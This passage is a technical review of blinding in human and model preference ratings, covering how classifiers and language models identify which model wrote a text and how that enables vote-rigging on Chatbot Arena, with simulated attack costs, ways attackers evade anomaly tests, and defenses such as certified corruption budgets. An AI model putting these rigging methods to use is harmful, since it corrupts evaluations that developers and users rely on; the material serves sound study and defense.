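A developer can recover some of this help by showing raters evidence without a verdict. For a pair of responses, the evidence might be quotations from reliable sources about the claims in both, or the results of running both programs. McAleese and colleagues did something similar by showing contractors a description of a known bug in some code before they compared critiques of it. These contractors agreed with one another more than contractors who had no description. Their agreement came from knowing a fact about the code rather than from copying, since the description didn't tell them which critique to prefer.

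Evidence takes more work than a score because somebody has to produce and check it. A model that picks the evidence can reveal which response it rates higher by criticizing only one, so it should examine both equally. Evidence doesn't help with questions of tone or style, where there is nothing to look up.

Another option is to show how confident the model is without showing which response it favors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tried this with 72 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some of them had to decide whether to hand the prediction over to a model without seeing what it had predicted. Showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but that alone did not make the final predictions more accurate. A preference rater who knew that two scores were far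 apart, but not which was higher, could not copy the model's choice. The rater might still look for a big difference that isn't there.

The developer can also show the score after the vote, as Arena does with model names. The server first stores the vote so that nobody can change it, then shows the score. The rater may then cast another vote, which the server records separately.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) shows why the vote should be locked. In the study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 right answers to wrong ones, and when it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers. Overall, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%. But if the researchers had kept only the final answers, they would have lost nearly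 half of the cases in which people knew better than the AI, which are the most useful ones for improving it.

Some evaluation tools let people answer before they see the model's verdict, then change their answer afterwards. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool for people who use language models as raters. Users can enter the verdict they expect, and the tool later displays the model's verdict and explanation beside it. When 15 practitioners tried it, some responded to disagreements by rewriting the model's instructions, and some by changing their own verdicts. That makes sense for EvalAssist, which is meant to help people work out what they want the model to look for. A project that collects preference ratings would need to record the changed verdicts in a separate column.

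Showing the score after the vote takes more of the rater's time, especially if the rater then votes again. It may also weaken the independence that the delay is meant to protect. A rater who sees the reward model's score after every vote learns which responses the model scores highly, and may start to anticipate its scores. Raters may also take less care if they know they will see the score. Revealing the scores only at the end of a session, or for a small random share of pairs, would limit both problems.

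### Raters who helped write a response

Blinding doesn't help when raters recognize a response because they worked on it. A rater who prompted a model for a draft and then edited it knows which response it is. Even accepting a draft unchanged affects the later vote, because the rater has already judged it good enough and voting against it would mean admitting a mistake.

McAleese and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 and documented how they dealt with it. Contractors reviewed code that ChatGPT had written and wrote critiques of it, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. Some started from a critique that CriticGPT had filled in, and they kept or deleted its comments more often than they edited them or added their own. The project produced critiques by people, by models, and by people working with a model.

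Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing their sources. Raters and writers came from the same pool, but in the evaluations the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. Critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

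The researchers didn't apply the same rule to their training data. For that data, a contractor inserted a bug into the code, described it, and then ranked three critiques written by models along with one made from the contractor's own description. The interface hid the sources, but contractors could easily recognize their own words. They typically rated their own critiques too highly compared with other people's ratings of the same critiques, although some did find a model's critique more helpful or complete.

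These rankings were used to train CriticGPT's reward model. The critiques based on the contractors' descriptions deserved a high rank in one respect, because they named a bug that was certainly there. But any extra credit the contractors gave to critiques based on their own descriptions would teach the reward model to value whatever else those critiques had in common, such as the way people phrase a bug report. Here the researchers at least knew about the bias, because they could compare the contractors' ratings with independent ones.

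### Separate raters and hidden records

The remedy is to have each response rated by people who had no part in writing it. The same workforce can write and rate if the software checks the record of who prompted, edited or accepted each response before it assigns a pair, and excludes those people from rating it. This excludes very few people from a large pool, but in a team of five specialists it may leave too few raters, and those who remain may recognize a colleague's work.

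The roles overlap because skilled raters are hard to train. Jain and colleagues used the same trained people to write the demonstrations for their fact-checking model and to compare its outputs for a reward model. Separating the roles means a new rater has to guess what a prompt was meant to achieve, which its author would know. A project can reduce this guessing by asking the author to write down, before any drafts exist, what a good response should contain, and showing that to the raters.

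Authors can still rate their own work if the project marks these ratings and keeps them out of training. Comparing them with independent ratings of the same responses shows how large the authors' bias is, as it did at OpenAI.

The interface also needs to hide who wrote each response, most reliably by keeping this information in a separate table. That table links each response's random identifier to the people and models that produced it, and records whether anyone edited the draft and how much. The ratings table holds only the identifiers, the rater, the order on the screen and the vote. Nobody joins the two tables until voting is over. If the source is kept in the same record, raters can still see it in a filename, an exported spreadsheet or the data that the web page loads, even when it isn't shown on the screen.

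Developers should keep the provenance table after the ratings are in so they can check whether raters favored assisted responses, find any ratings by authors that were missed earlier, and repeat the analysis if they later discover a leak.

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind with language models as raters. Five models answered the same 25 prompts, and then all five ranked the answers. The answers had labels such as "Answer 1" and appeared in a random order for each rater. Khan stored the key linking labels to models separately and used it only after the rankings were complete. Shuffling matters for drafts too, because editing tools tend to keep a draft in a fixed place, and anyone who has used the tool will recognize that place.

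Khan also told the models to answer in plain text, so that formatting wouldn't distinguish them. Drafts need similar cues removed, because an edited response may contain highlighted changes, comments from the assisting model or a different font. Removing these does no harm, but removing headings and lists can, as Khan acknowledges, change how a model expresses its answer. Raters will then be judging text that real users would never see.

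An assisting model, like a person, should not influence the vote on a draft it wrote. If it wrote one of the two drafts, either a different model should write the comments on both, or nobody should see the comments until after the vote. Khan's five raters each ranked their own answer along with the others, so they may have favored it. Since the hidden table records who wrote every answer, raters' rankings of their own answers can be filtered out at the end.

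## Recognizing a model from its text and voting on that knowledge

Even when the interface hides every record of who wrote a response, a rater can still identify the author from the text. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. For any prompt, some responses are therefore far more likely than others, and these probabilities differ between models. One model might usually open with a heading and write 400 words, while another usually writes 150 words of plain text.

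Small differences in style can together reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose model A uses a certain phrase in 30% of its answers and model B uses it in 10%, and a reader knows that one of them wrote an answer but considers both equally likely. If the phrase appears, the odds are 3 to 1 that A wrote it. If three independent features of this kind appear, the odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Real features overlap, since a model that uses many headings probably also uses many lists, so the odds grow more slowly, but an answer of a few hundred words has many features to combine.

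Researchers call identifying a model from its text de-anonymization. Several teams have measured how well programs can do it, either by asking the model which model it is or by training a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to tell one model's text from another's. Whether people can do it by eye is a separate question.

### Asking the model who it is

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, asked each model five questions about its identity, 1,000 times each, and counted a success when the answer contained the name of the model or its company. For the seven models in their results, "Who are you?" worked between 92% and 100% of the time. The wording made a large difference; when asked how it would define its role or identity as an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified itself every time and GPT-4o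 mini never did. Most answers gave only the model family, such as "Llama", without the version.

Arena discards conversations that reveal a model's identity, so asking a model who made it is a poor way to influence its ranking. Asking still works well for finding out which companies are testing models there, because an unreleased model can name its company even when Arena lists it under a codename.

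Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied private testing on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by asking models who they were. Between January and March 2025, their program entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and voted only for ties in case Arena failed to discard a battle. They attributed 64 unreleased models to 10 companies and could not attribute another 14. The figure of 64 is approximate, because their list by company adds up to 75 models with Arena's separate image leaderboard and 56 without it. Meta alone had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

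A model may identify itself wrongly or not at all. Some models that named OpenAI or Google were part of an experiment by Arena's team, so the researchers attributed them by codename instead. A model called "raspberry" did not reveal its identity in most of its answers and named Amazon in only three.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to it about unequal treatment. Arena, which knows who owns each model, published a reply disputing many of the paper's claims, including how much private testing raises a score, but it did not dispute the attributions. Arena counted nine unreleased models from Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as from companies like OpenAI and xAI. Singh and colleagues list six for Cohere, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. This rough comparison suggests that the program missed some models, though Arena's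 count covers a longer period.

### Training a classifier on a model's answers

Anyone can collect training examples for a classifier by sending prompts to models under their real names. Huang and colleagues gathered 50 answers from each of 22 models to each test prompt, then trained simple classifiers to separate a target model's answers from a mixture of the other models' answers. Half of the examples came from the target model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

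On English prompts, classifiers that knew only the length of an answer recognized the model with 63% to 78% accuracy, which is better than guessing. Classifiers that counted how often each word appeared, ignoring word order, reached 92% to 96%. With the best prompts for each model, accuracy passed 95% for most models.

Classifying these responses was easier than recognizing a model in ordinary conversation, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each prompt. Each one only had to classify answers to a question that had appeared many times in its training data.

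Later classifiers don't have this limitation. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to choose among 25 models. On prompts not seen in training, it named the right model about 79% of the time (guessing would give 4%), and the right model was among its top five guesses about 97% of the time. They also collected answers from three models through Arena's site, and the classifier identified between 22 and 30 answers out of 30, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

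Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a small language model as a classifier in much the same way as a reward model, on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the target model's response labeled "preferred". They included imitations of the target's answers, which forced the classifier to learn finer differences. The targets were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Given one answer by the target and one by another model, the classifier identified the target's answer 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 63% to 89% for a method based on counting words.

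These pairs closely resemble the votes of raters who always favor one model's name, so the result also shows that a reward model could learn such a bias from the text alone.

High accuracy in these tests doesn't translate directly to an arena. In Cho and Kim's test, one of the two answers always came from the target, and Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models. In an arena with 129 equally common models, each appears in only 1.6% of battles. If a classifier correctly flagged 95% of the battles that include the target and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, then in 10,000 battles it would flag about 147 correctly and 492 wrongly. More than three out of four flagged battles wouldn't include the target.

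### Language models that name the author

A classifier needs examples of every model it must recognize, but leading language models have already read a great deal of text by other models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reading is enough for them to name the author of a text. The researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five leading models then read one text at a time and tried to name the company, family and exact model behind it, without a list of candidates, web access or sample texts for comparison.

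The table shows how often each answer was right. The first two percentage columns show how often the answer about the company was right, split by who made the model that wrote the text.

| Model that read the text | Company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, for texts from the other eight | Company, for all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
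| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Three of the five models almost always recognized text from the three best-known companies. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much worse, mostly because they answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" regardless of the text.

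Naming the exact model was much harder, and success depended on how long the model had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. A rater who wants to favor a company only needs to recognize the company, but a rater who wants to favor one new model has to distinguish it from the company's other models. For now, a classifier trained on the new model's answers works better for this.

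The models also explained their answers. For GPT, they cited frequent hedged claims, short, aphoristic lines, and the lack of a comma before the last item in a list. For Claude, they cited quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and for Gemini, stacked adjectives and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. These explanations don't prove how the models reached their answers, but the models largely agreed on each company's habits, many of which are details of punctuation that a reader could easily overlook.

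The three strongest readers also consistently mistook two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for Claude, attributing at least 89% of their texts to it. This fits Anthropic's reports that the companies behind them had trained models on Claude's output, and a separate statistical analysis also found that their style resembled Claude's. A rater who favored Claude's style could therefore end up voting for Kimi.

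These were full-length stories and articles, which contain more clues than a short chat reply, so accuracy on ordinary battles would probably be lower. The researchers also asked directly who the author was, so the test shows that a language model rater could often tell which company wrote a response when the name is hidden, but not that it uses this knowledge when it rates.

Hiding whether a person or a model wrote a response is also hard when the rater is a language model. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. Individual people are recognizable mainly if they have published a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, but Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it said it didn't know at all. Most contractors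 who write responses for training data are probably unknown to the models too, so a language model might tell that a person wrote their text without identifying the writer.

### How many points recognition is worth

Suppose that 20% of voters recognize a model and always choose it, and that the other 80% split evenly between it and its opponents. The model wins

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

or 60% of its battles. On the leaderboard scale, this is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.60/0.40), or about 70 points, for a model that is no better than its opponents.

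More generally, if a share s of voters recognizes an otherwise average model and always chooses it, the model gains

400 × log₁₀((1 + s)/(1 − s))

points. This comes to about 17 points if 5% of voters do this and 3.5 points if 1% do. Voters who recognize the model and vote against it cancel out others who vote for it. If 12% always choose it and 8% always reject it, the gain is only 14 points.

Recognition helps weak models more than strong ones. If 20% of voters always choose a model, it gains about 92 Elo points if it would otherwise win 36% of its battles, but only about 57 if it would otherwise win 64%, because the stronger model would have won most of those votes anyway.

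To create this effect, one person has to cast 20% of a model's total votes. That takes 750 votes for a model with 3,000 honest votes and 7,500 for a model with 30,000, so it is much easier to shift the result for a model with few votes.

Much smaller numbers of votes can matter when two models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 changed which model came first. Those two were chosen because removing them would affect the ranking most, and the result mainly shows that the top two models were practically level. Still, a leak that changed only one vote in a thousand would affect about 57 votes in a set this size. Most of these would involve other models or cancel out, but a couple of influential ones could be enough to decide first place.

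### Simulated attacks on a ranking

Huang and colleagues added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones to estimate how many votes an attacker would need to change a model's rank. The simulated attacker recognized the target model with 95% accuracy and voted for or against it whenever that model seemed to appear. Among the top five models, moving up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and moving from fifth place to first took 3,127. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models have fewer votes, 381 votes moved a model up four places.

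The smallest of these figures is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which moved from fifth place to fourth with 322 votes added to its existing 47,703. By the formula above, it gained only about two points, so it must have started very close to the model in fourth place.

The attacker also has to submit many more prompts than votes, because the target rarely appears. Those 322 votes required about 18,000 prompts, and reaching first place required about 206,000. Most of the published vote counts are about 1.6% of the corresponding prompt counts, which is the share of battles in which a given one of the 129 models appears. The vote counts seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. Those extra votes would make the attacker's activity easier to notice than the counts suggest.

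Better recognition doesn't shorten this wait by much. In Cho and Kim's simulations, their more accurate classifier reduced the number of prompts needed by about 19% compared with earlier methods.

Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the target model's rank by voting in battles between two other models, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all ratings together. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its rating falls, and the target may overtake it.

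An attacker who added 20,000 votes and always knew which models were answering could raise a model by about 10 places by voting in every battle, compared with about 4 by voting only in battles that included that model. In a more realistic simulation, with a trained classifier and 25 models, the gain from voting in every battle averaged 3 to 5 places. The researchers also report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

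Hiding the models' identities in some battles weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The target rose 8 places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in 10% of battles, and 4 to 6 places when the attacker couldn't identify them in half. These results are for small models that started well down the ranking, where neighboring models often have similar scores, so they can't be applied directly to models at the top.

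Neither team tried this on the live site. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, and Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard this way.

### Making votes expensive

Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how fast users could submit prompts, and checks for malicious users when Huang and colleagues worked with it on further defenses. At the time of their paper, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Huang and colleagues compare such measures by what they add to the cost of an attack:

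cost = accounts × price of an account + prompts × price of a prompt + price of the classifier

Without defenses, one account is enough and prompts cost almost nothing, so the total cost is roughly that of the classifier, an estimated $440.

Requiring logins makes accounts more expensive for an attacker, and rate limits force the attacker to use more of them. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, the 18,000 prompts that moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place would take 180 accounts. A tighter limit would require more accounts but also frustrate honest users who type many prompts. People may also ask different questions if they have to log in and no longer feel anonymous.

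Rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, would raise an attacker's cost per prompt. Huang and colleagues estimated that training a classifier for each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20. At that price, the 18,000 prompts would cost about $40,000 and the 206,000 needed for first place about $450,000. But this estimate assumes that each classifier works for only one prompt. The classifiers of Min and colleagues and of Cho and Kim also work on prompts they weren't trained on, so the actual cost would probably be much lower.

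None of these measures affects ordinary users who recognize a model and vote for it out of loyalty, because they have one account each, write their own prompts and pass any test of whether they are human.

### Detecting unusual voters

An arena can also compare each user's votes with those of other users. If ordinary users prefer a certain model in 30% of its battles, the probability that one of them would pick it ten times in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test that flags a user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users produce votes as improbable as that user's.

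The test detected attackers who voted for the target and chose at random in other battles. It failed against attackers whose other votes agreed with the public ranking. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered ratings to expose attackers whose votes follow them too closely. In their simulations, larger alterations exposed more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

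At a 1% threshold, the test would also wrongly flag about 900 of the 90,000 people who voted on Arena up to January 2024. It can't distinguish an attacker from a person with unusual taste, whose votes a preference ranking should count. A fan who only occasionally recognizes a favorite model would rarely cast enough unusual votes to be flagged.

Min and colleagues tested three defenses, and none stopped the attacks completely. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. Their version of the test for unusual voters had the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found.

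The third defense discards any vote that contradicts a strong prediction from the current ratings. At the strictest setting, it discarded every vote against a model that had more than a 70% predicted chance of winning. The target still rose 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 at the most lenient setting. The filter also distorts honest results. If one model really wins 75% of its battles against another, the strictest setting discards the 25% it loses, so it appears to win every time.

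### Certified limits on corrupted votes

Another approach is to assume that some votes will be corrupt and calculate how many a result can withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose in *Certified Corruption Budgets* that a leaderboard publish a number B beside each claim that one model beats another. With 95% confidence, either the claim is true or more than B votes were corrupt. The guarantee holds however many votes an attacker forges, even if the attacker can see B and attack when the comparison is close.

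The calculation works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the leading model will win. If the two models are equally good, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so a larger fortune is evidence that the leader is better. With a bet of size λ, each win multiplies the money by 1 + λ/2 and each loss by 1 − λ/2. A forged vote can therefore multiply the money by at most 1 + λ/2, and B is the number of such multiplications that the gambler could lose and still have $20. If K is the money after all the votes, then

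B = ln(K/20) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down

Suppose the leader wins 1,100 of 2,000 battles, or 55%, and λ is 0.2. Each win multiplies the money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9, so K is 1.1¹¹⁰⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰⁰, or about $22,400. The formula gives B = 73. Without its 200 extra wins, the leader would be tied with the other model, so no method could guarantee the claim if 200 votes were forged. B is lower than 200 because some of the lead could also be due to chance.

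Changing an existing vote does more damage than adding one, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. In the example, the claim holds for at most 34 changed votes. Khosravi and Huo prove that the limit for forged votes doesn't apply to changed ones.

They applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. The ranking of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when making claims about all pairs at once, they couldn't certify that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to make ordinary confidence intervals support a false order.

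The published limit doesn't count loyal voters as corrupt, since their votes are genuine. A reader who thinks some voters recognized the models can still compare the limit with the number of votes this likely changed. In the example, if voters recognized the models in 4% of the 2,000 battles and all 80 of them chose the leader, about 38 would otherwise have voted for the other model. The claim can withstand only 34 changed votes, so the leader's 55% would no longer guarantee that it is the better model.

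## Whether human raters recognize models, and how to test it

Software can often name the company whose model wrote a text, but a person comparing two answers may not be able to. Raters might recognize that a text is AI-written, which matters when a ranking or training set includes both human and model responses. They might also tell one model's text from another's, which matters in arenas, where every answer comes from a model. Researchers have often tested whether people can spot AI text but seem to have rarely tested whether people can tell models apart.

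### Telling AI text from human text

Ordinary readers got worse at spotting AI text as models improved. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) summarizes an experiment in which people were right about texts from OpenAI's GPT-2 58% of the time and about texts from its successor, GPT-3, 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Training the participants didn't raise their accuracy above 57% on any kind of text. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, report 52% accuracy for news articles by GPT-3 and note that people do better on longer texts.

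More recent results are mixed. The workers in the label experiment by Zhu and colleagues did no better than chance on two of three tasks. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study in which linguists identified AI-generated academic writing only 38.9% of the time. But *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that both therapists and people without that training could tell AI answers from therapists' answers well above chance, though with some difficulty.

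The right figure for chance isn't always obvious. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counselling sessions, two-thirds of which had a language model as the therapist. The experts identified the therapist correctly as human or AI 56% of the time, which the paper describes as below a chance accuracy of 67%. But someone would score 67% by calling every transcript AI. The experts called about 56% of them AI, and a person who did that at random would be right about 52% of the time. So the experts did slightly better than guessing, although they agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

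People who often use chatbots for writing seem to be much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, 30 from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that GPT-4o had written to the same titles. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit flagged 93% of the AI articles as AI and 3% of the human ones. The other four, who never used chatbots or used them only for other things, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones.

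The five frequent users then judged four more sets of 60 articles. Across all five sets, their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. The table shows the share that each reader got right, calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates. In the third set, Russell and colleagues had the articles paraphrased, and in the fifth, they prompted OpenAI's o1-pro to sound human.

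| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 48% |
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Even a skilled reader can fail on an unfamiliar model. Reader 3 took informal writing as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote to sound human. Five people are far too few to say how common this skill is. The researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first reader, who had done almost perfectly on the first set of articles.

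Professional raters and regular arena users read a lot of chatbot text, so they are probably closer to these five than to the four who couldn't tell. A project can't identify skilled raters by asking how confident they are, because the four poor judges rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the frequent users' 4.39. The poor judges suspected any text with rare words or a neutral tone, while the frequent users looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The frequent users also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while models tend to use variations such as "notes" and "explains".

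### Telling one model from another

Both answers in an arena come from AI models, so knowing that a text is AI-written doesn't help raters identify which model wrote it. Direct experiments on whether people can tell two models apart are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Three readers who had never used Claude still identified at least 97% of its articles as AI-written, so they must have relied on habits that Claude shares with the models they knew. Those habits can't be used to tell one model from another. Reader 2, who hadn't used Claude either, relied more on vocabulary and did much worse, because Claude overused different words from the models that reader knew. This suggests that people can learn one model's vocabulary, and that someone who knew the vocabularies of two models might be able to tell them apart. However, this is one reader's result, and nobody asked that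 reader to name the model.

The models tested by Desai and colleagues could name the company behind a text, but a person may miss the clues they used. The developer of the blind test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o expected visitors to notice the difference in style and tried to remove it, but didn't measure whether they could tell which model wrote each response.

Arena users also guess which company is behind a codename. These guesses are anecdotes, even when the company later confirms one, because people remember and repeat the correct guesses and nobody counts the others. A correct guess also doesn't show that the user recognized the writing, since users can ask the model who made it, as Singh and colleagues did. The guesses would be useful as evidence only if users recorded them, with their reasons, before the announcement, and someone checked every one against what the companies confirmed.

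Researchers could test directly and cheaply whether people recognize models by showing them two answers to the same prompt, one from each of two named models in random order, and asking which model wrote which. If people are right 60% of the time, about 195 independent guesses give an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than chance. If they are right 55% of the time, it takes about 780. Researchers should report results separately for people who use both models often, because an average over everyone could hide a small group who are nearly always right.

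### Measuring whether blinding held

A project that hides the source can also ask its own raters to guess it. Medical researchers do the same when they ask patients whether they think they took the drug or the placebo. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index for the answers that runs from −1 to 1. Researchers calculate it separately for each arm, meaning each group of patients who got the same treatment. In the notation of Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, it is the share who guess their own arm minus the share who guess the other arm, or

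index = (correct − wrong) / all asked

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. Perfect blinding would produce an index of 0, while 1 means everyone guessed correctly and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. For preference ratings, an arm would be all the responses from one source.

Suppose a project asks 100 raters whether a person or a model wrote a response that in fact came from a model. If 40 are right, 20 are wrong and 40 say they don't know, the index is

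(40 − 20) / 100 = 0.20

This would happen if 20 raters recognized the source and 40 guessed at random, since the guessers would split into 20 right and 20 wrong. The index can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the share of raters who recognized the source, and that share limits how many points loyal voters can add to a model.

With only 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval for this index runs from about 0.05 to 0.35. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list two rough cut-offs for acceptable blinding, below 0.2 or, less strictly, below 0.3. The index in this example equals the stricter cut-off, and its interval extends past both. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise against relying on the cut-offs, and here the interval is more informative than a verdict of "blind" or "not blind".

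Letting people say "don't know" should make little difference to the index if those people have no idea. In a trial of a cholesterol drug, researchers pressed the people who had said "don't know" to guess. Of those who had taken the drug, 79 guessed the drug and 86 guessed the placebo, which is close to an even split. If the 40 unsure raters in the worked example also split evenly, 20 would be right and 20 wrong, and the index would still be 0.20.

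He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, used the index to test whether cardiologists could recognize AI work. The cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans. For each scan, either an AI or a sonographer (a technician who takes ultrasound images) had first estimated how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. After each review, the cardiologist guessed whether the AI or the sonographer had made the estimate. They were right for 32.3% of scans, wrong for 24.2% and unsure about 43.4%. Based on the counts, the index was 0.075 for the AI's estimates and 0.088 for the sonographers', although the paper's text swaps these two figures. Both are well within the stricter cut-off.

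A project needs the index for both sources, because one alone can mislead. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives an example from acupuncture. Among patients who got real acupuncture, 33 guessed that it was real and 11 that it was a sham. Among those who got the sham, 36 guessed real and 9 guessed sham. About the same share of both groups (75% and 80%) believed they had the real treatment, so patients couldn't tell. Yet counting only these guesses, the index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, and either value alone looks like a serious failure of blinding. Their sum is close to 0, which correctly suggests that the blinding held. Raters who think that every polished answer comes from a model would produce the same pattern.

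The problem doesn't arise when raters see a pair of responses and have to say which came from the model and which from the person, because labeling one also labels the other.

The index also assumes two possible sources. If raters choose among 25 equally common models, random guesses are right 4% of the time, so the index would be −0.92 even if nobody recognized a model. An arena could instead ask raters to choose between the true model and another picked at random, so that a random guess is right 50% of the time.

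### When a guess follows the vote

People tend to credit the answer they prefer to the model they favor, so a correct guess doesn't always mean that the rater recognized the model. Suppose model A writes the better answer in 70 of 100 battles with model B. The raters are all fans of A, but they can't recognize either model, and they always vote for the better answer. When the arena then asks which answer A wrote, each rater names the one they voted for. They are right 70 times and wrong 30 times, so the index is 0.40, even though the blinding was perfect. If they had all been fans of B, the index would be −0.40.

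Clinical researchers have known for decades that asking people to guess which treatment was given mixes up failures of blinding with correct hunches about which drug works. Sackett (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, gave this as the reason his group didn't ask patients or doctors at the end of a trial which drug they thought the patient had taken. His group had asked doctors to guess in an early stroke trial. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) reports that the doctors expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to work best and believed that the patients who did well had taken it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective.

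The best evidence that people do this with AI work comes from *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026), which analyzed a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the test, 11,123 readers judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and half of them got 60% or fewer right. Afterward, 9,152 readers named a favorite that they had also judged. They had called their favorite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was still 22.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how often each reader answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone.

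The gap was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4 points), so readers weren't simply recognizing good human art. They were about 21 points more accurate on a human-made favorite than on other human-made pictures, and about 21 points less accurate on an AI-made favorite than on other AI-made pictures. Liking a picture made them more likely to say "human" but no better at telling human art from AI art.

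The effect was larger among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points) than among those with the highest (16.6 points), as one would expect if people attribute what they like to the source they favor. But it persisted among the enthusiasts, so favoritism can't be the whole explanation. People may also treat being moved by a picture as evidence that a person made it. The readers of one blog aren't typical of raters, and the study doesn't show whether fans of Claude attribute good answers to Claude in the same way, though it would be surprising if company loyalty had no such effect.

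### Asking before or after the vote

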